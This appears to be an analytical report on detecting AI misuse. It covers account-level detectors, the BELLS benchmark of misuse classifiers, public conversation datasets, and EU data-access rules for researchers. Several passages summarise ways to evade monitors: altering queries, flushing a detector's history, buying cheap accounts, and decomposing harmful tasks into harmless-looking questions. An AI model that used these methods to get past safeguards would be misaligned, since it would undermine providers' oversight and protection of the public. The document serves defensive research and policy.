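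Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but the detector caught one an average of 288 times and the other 6,377 times. The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by altering each picture to make successive queries look less alike. The best version of this attack worked 76% of the time and was still detected 97 times.

An attacker could avoid bans by sending enough irrelevant pictures to push the suspicious ones out of the record. If the detector stored the last 10,000 queries, this would raise the cost of one misleading picture from about $20 to about $1,500 at the prices Google then charged. Buying accounts could be much cheaper, since 97 would cost less than $4 at the four cents each that researchers paid for fake Twitter accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account takes some money or effort, such as getting a valid payment card, and the value of their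 defence depends heavily on how much.

False alarms are another difficulty, and Chen and colleagues concede that a real service might need a rate below 0.1%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived limits on how much such detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues' detector also cannot catch an attack that someone prepares on a different model and submits only once. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) later tested this detector and three similar ones, and found them highly vulnerable to attackers who learned from each rejection or ban.

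Researchers have since given language models a similar test. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) lets the defender follow a user across separate conversations and lets the attacker also use a weaker model. The most effective attack was decomposition, in which the attacker breaks a harmful task into questions that look harmless on their own. A test that scored each prompt separately would have missed it. Decomposition outperformed leading jailbreaks and often got past a monitor that looked for groups of related questions.

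### Why the setup lasted

A fixed collection of pictures gives every laboratory the same test, and Gilmer and colleagues think that quantifiable rules encouraged follow-up papers. An enforcement system is much harder to share. Apruzzese and colleagues report that researchers struggle to find a realistic system they can test openly, or to build one themselves. Researchers also had few records of real abuse. They could still study accounts and enforcement without a company's help, though less realistically. Chen and colleagues needed only a standard set of 60,000 small pictures and some simulated accounts.

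Researchers also had a defensible reason to leave accounts out. Security designers try not to depend on secrets that an attacker might learn, so many robustness researchers assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the model. He could do all his testing on his own computer, where a ban would not stop him. That assumption is correct for an open-weight model but too pessimistic for one that a company keeps on its servers. The assumption and the convenience of a shared test probably explain most of the neglect.

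The rewards of publishing may have contributed to this omission. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference, and each broken defence created an opportunity to publish a new one. Carlini and Wagner, who helped write that paper, began studying account-level defences the following year, partly because defending the classifier alone had proved difficult.

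Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Attack papers usually counted queries instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

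These figures cover the papers that conferences published but not those that reviewers rejected. A collection of sound papers on enforcement that reviewers had rejected as mere operations work would be better evidence that incentives kept the subject out.

The division between professions only partly explains why robustness research left out accounts and enforcement. Image researchers did work largely apart from the older field of spam and malware detection, as Gilmer and colleagues note. But security researchers had also often focused only on the model. The 88 papers came from security conferences, and 78 of them considered only deep learning, although real systems like Facebook's also use simpler methods.

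Secrecy explains the lack of detail about providers' methods better than it explains the lack of research. Providers hide some of their methods, as OpenAI did in the Cambodian case. Chen and colleagues would also keep their trained detector private, and might delay a ban so that the attacker could not tell which picture had caused it, but they released the code for their method. Providers could similarly publish a design and keep its settings secret.

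### Whether safety belongs to the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection to studying models alone. Their AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that whether an answer is safe usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the harmful content on the page it links to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general laboratory work, and a propagandist can have a model summarise true stories and add the misleading context himself.

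Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to sit outside the model, for instance in email scanners, except those against content that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children. They also think finding abusive accounts is technically far easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator may have hundreds of queries to examine, more time, and sometimes evidence of intent from an attack that has already happened. But they acknowledge that companies had published little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked.

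According to the essay, research focused on models because this suited everyone. Companies could decide whether a model was safe to release, researchers could apply the methods they already had, and responsibility for harm would be fairly clear. This is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that these motives shaped anyone's research.

The argument works best for scams and propaganda, where the text itself is often harmless. It goes too far for weapons, since Anthropic's classifiers blocked detailed help with chemical weapons without refusing all chemistry, though its later restrictions did shut out legitimate biologists. Models also have more context than they did in 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has plenty of evidence of what its user is doing. A provider can supply more evidence, as OpenAI does when it makes GPT-6 Astra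 stricter with accounts it considers risky.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar division in safety engineering. In what they call "downstream" safety, engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns, for example, whether a language model can produce bomb-making instructions, whatever product it ends up in.

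There is a good case for continuing robustness research. A researcher can measure how well a model resists jailbreaks without knowing who will use it, and the result is useful to every company that builds on the model. Those companies may want different limits, since a security firm with verified access needs help that a homework app should refuse, but they all need the model to keep to the limits they choose. Jailbreak resistance also protects against misuse in a user's first request, before the account has any history.

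## What outside researchers can see of real misuse

A researcher needs the account's history to study what happens after that first request, and normally only the provider has it. Outsiders can test a public model as often as they can afford to, but they cannot see who else is using it or what the provider does about those users.

| What the provider holds | Questions outsiders cannot answer without it |
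|---|---|
| Links between accounts | How many people are behind the abuse? Do banned users return? |
| Payment and network data | Who supplies the accounts? Would stopping one supplier make them more expensive? |
| Failed attempts | How many people give up after a refusal? How many tries does a real attacker need? |
| Enforcement outcomes | How soon do bans come, how often are they wrong, and what had the user already obtained? |

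Published cases of misuse leave out failed attempts, so outside researchers can't tell from them alone how often a service stops misuse. Suppose two services each publish 20 cases of successful misuse. If 40 people tried on the first service and 20,000 on the second, the first stopped half of them and the second stopped 99.9%, but an outsider would see 20 cases from each.

### Public chats, forums and case reports

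Some researchers have collected conversations themselves. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free use of ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. They collected a million conversations, each labeled with a country and a scrambled network address, so a researcher can see that two conversations came from the same address without learning what it was. Zhao and colleagues warn that because users didn't have to register, the service may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid writing elsewhere. But careful criminals would be unlikely to use a service that publishes their messages, so the collection probably overrepresents crude abuse and underrepresents serious crime.

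*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, with 25 models. They come from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Many visitors were there to test models, so someone who asked for bomb-making instructions may only have been curious how the model would respond. The published files don't identify users, so researchers can't follow one person from one conversation to the next.

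Neither collection includes records of payments or bans, and both are small for studying rare harms. At the rate given earlier of one weapons-project conversation in ten million, a random sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

Jailbreaks from forums have a different bias, toward what people choose to share. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,405 jailbreaks from places such as Reddit and Discord. Like the collection Piet and colleagues used, it leaves out methods that attackers keep private. A jailbreak may also be popular because people use it for minor things, such as making a model swear.

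Companies' case reports come closest to supplying the missing evidence, because their investigators can link accounts and see what users did. But the companies choose which cases to report, and they get better publicity from networks they caught than from ones they missed. Even Anthropic's study of 832 banned attackers was selective. Cases uncovered by others are a useful check. For example, much of what is known about the breaches of Mexican government agencies comes from files on the attacker's servers, although such evidence is available only when an attacker is careless.

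### Testing the detectors that outsiders can reach

Researchers can at least test the misuse detectors that companies sell or give away. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of these detectors with general language models. Its benchmark, BELLS, varies how harmful a prompt is and whether a jailbreak disguises it. BELLS has 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, that cover 11 kinds of harm. The researchers turned these into more than 5,000 disguised versions by encoding the text, wrapping it in a story, or having another model revise the prompt repeatedly until it worked.

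They gave the general models little more than an instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The table shows some of the results for four specialised detectors (NeMo, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard) and three general models. The paper's main table appears to swap the labels for plain and disguised prompts, so the columns here follow the paper's breakdown by type of harm.

| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
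|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones. It seems to have responded to the style of a jailbreak rather than the content of the request. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's blog post about the work, reports that some detectors flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The researchers conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability, so developers should build detectors from strong general models.

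The score is less informative than the separate columns. Half of it depends on not flagging plain harmless prompts, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5. It also excludes harmless requests in jailbreak templates, where some of the specialised detectors did worst. A 1.5% false positive rate is high for a large service. On the hypothetical service from the earlier explanation of recall, GPT-4 would catch about 87 of the 100 abusive conversations a day and flag about 1,500 harmless ones.

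Some of the comparison may also be unfair. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in recognising jailbreaks and similar attacks, so their makers might not expect them to catch plain harmful requests. The team replies that a real service faces both kinds of prompt. GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which could favour it. However, two human experts reviewed the harmful and borderline labels, and the researchers kept a separate set for testing GPT-4.

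A further experiment compared how general models classified a prompt with how they responded to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response contradicted its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's did on more than half. Usually the model answered a prompt it would label harmful or refused one it would label harmless. A provider might therefore prevent some misuse by asking the model to classify each request first, though this would add delay and expense.

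Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic run on their own models, and they know of no public, general evaluation of those systems. Their results, from early 2025, are therefore weak evidence of how well leading providers detect abuse. BELLS also tests only one message at a time.

### Why providers keep the records to themselves

Users' privacy is the best reason for AI companies to withhold conversations from outside researchers. Removing names is often not enough to hide who users are, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. An academic's access to user data has also been misused before, when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got Facebook users' data through an academic's app. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold statistics such as estimated recall (the share of misuse that a company detects) or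 the median time to a ban, because they reveal nothing about any one user.

Companies also apply the argument selectively. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS pointed out that platforms had called their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to customers. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google how it must share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search (*Alphabet specification proceedings*). Google objected to "dangerously ineffective privacy protections", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU 'overreach'*. Google may be right about the protections, but it also has an interest in keeping the data from its rivals.

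The risk of helping attackers justifies secrecy about detection rules, thresholds and current investigations. Mariaccia and colleagues keep most of their prompts private so that nobody can misuse them or train a detector to pass the test. Publishing overall results is less dangerous, because an attacker who learns that a monitor catches 60% of abuse still doesn't know how to evade it, although he may choose that provider over one that catches 90%. Publishing six months late would give the provider time to improve.

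A provider may have two legal concerns about sharing data on misuse. Releasing personal data may break privacy law, which is a good reason to release it only under controlled conditions. The provider may also worry that records of missed warnings would help others sue it, as British Columbia and families from Tumbler Ridge are suing OpenAI. Its lawyers might understandably advise silence for that reason, but the public has an interest in learning about those failures.

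Commercial interest is the weakest justification, though it may have the most influence. A provider that reported 60% recall would look worse than a rival that reported nothing. Requiring every large provider to report the same measurements would remove most of this disadvantage. Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can estimate the share of its revenue that comes from users who break its rules when investors need to know it.

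### Europe's legal route to the data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first time it had put a chatbot in this category. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU. The additional duties that come with the designation begin in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*.

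Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two routes to a service's data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40(12) covers data anyone can see on the service and is open to nonprofit researchers without formal vetting. This helps people who study public posts, but chatbot conversations are mostly private. A study of misuse would need internal data, which Article 40(4) covers. A national regulator must first vet the researchers, and their project must concern a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as illegal content or a threat to public security.

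Large-scale fraud or help with weapons could plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether the right extends beyond web searches to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The right would probably still not cover misuse through OpenAI's API, which is a separate product.

A similar dispute surrounds Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to produce at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok is either part of X or a related system, yet X left it out of all three of its annual risk reports. The Commission is investigating. If X can decide for itself that its duties don't cover Grok, OpenAI could try to exclude ordinary chats in the same way.

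The route to internal data has been slow so far. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that nobody had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators still had not approved any application. Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that the group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google, but AlgorithmWatch's own account, from the week the route opened, describes only a request.

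In *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), two members of a research team describe their rejected request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts users had reported and internal moderation guidelines. The team applied on the first possible day and waited nearly four months. The Irish regulator found that they had failed five of seven requirements. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. The two members now advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

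Applicants must also justify a request for records they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller described these as highly superficial. A researcher who wanted OpenAI's enforcement records would have to guess which fields it keeps, such as the time of the first flag or links to earlier accounts. Even a successful applicant would depend on the company to supply complete data. A Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* recommends checking the data against other sources, including transparency reports and court documents.

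The Act's public reports don't fill the gap. Anthropic's report includes harmful web addresses that an outside search provider blocked, which has little to do with misuse of the model. Designated services must also publish risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these documents do not establish whether companies keep users safe. Auditors can disagree with the companies, though. Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

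### What happened to social media research

Many social media researchers once relied on data that companies supplied voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Boutopoulou led the research for a British taskforce, which found in September 2026 that significant barriers to access remained, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

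A legal right to data did not immediately restore the access researchers had lost. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of researchers' applications in which X had not given any applicant direct access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster vetting. X has six months to carry out the plan. The EU's advisory board considered it insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

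People who study chatbot misuse have less to work with than social media researchers, who can still read public posts and copy some of them by hand if they lose official access. Nobody outside the provider can browse other people's private chats. Voluntary data releases by AI companies would be welcome, but X and Meta have shown how easily a company can withdraw access once researchers depend on it.

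### Protection for testers, and access for governments

Researchers who test a service by trying to misuse it risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows disclosure rules, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work. To stop abusers from posing as researchers, companies could have an independent body such as a university review applicants, or let suspended researchers appeal.

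The second commitment needs to change for studies of detection, because a tester who cannot be banned cannot measure how quickly the company bans people. The company could let its reviewers treat the account normally and restore it afterwards. Testers could then run planted-account tests without the company's day-to-day help, but they still could not see the logs, so they would learn nothing about real abusers.

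Government institutes can get deeper access to models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, can test models with safeguards switched off, but its published results don't cover how many customers misuse them. An institute could inspect logs under secrecy rules and publish totals, but users may object more strongly to a government reading their conversations than to a university doing so.

Outside researchers have given companies leads, but they generally cannot search the indicators that companies share with each other. If companies published the domains and network addresses from closed cases, researchers could look for the same operation elsewhere and check who was behind it. They could not do this with Anthropic's 2025 espionage report.

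### A minimal useful release

A provider could answer many of the questions in the first table without publishing any conversations. It could release a random sample of its bans, with one row for each case, showing:

- the kind of misuse, and whether a classifier, a reviewer or an outside tip revealed it
- the hours from the first known harmful answer to the first flag, and from the flag to the ban
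- the number of linked accounts, and whether the provider had banned any of them before
- whether the user appealed, and the result.

People would be harder to identify if the provider gave hours elapsed instead of dates, and ranges instead of exact numbers of accounts. With a sample of 1,000 bans, researchers could estimate how often a common outcome occurs to within about three percentage points. But if only one ban in 1,000 concerned biology, the sample would probably contain one such case or none, so the provider should sample each kind of misuse separately and publish the total number of bans for each. If a kind of misuse has only a handful of cases, vetted researchers could examine them on the provider's premises.

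A second sample should cover users whose requests a filter blocked, including how many attempts each user made and whether any later succeeded. The provider would also have to report how many planted accounts it failed to catch, since a list of bans includes only the abusers the provider found.
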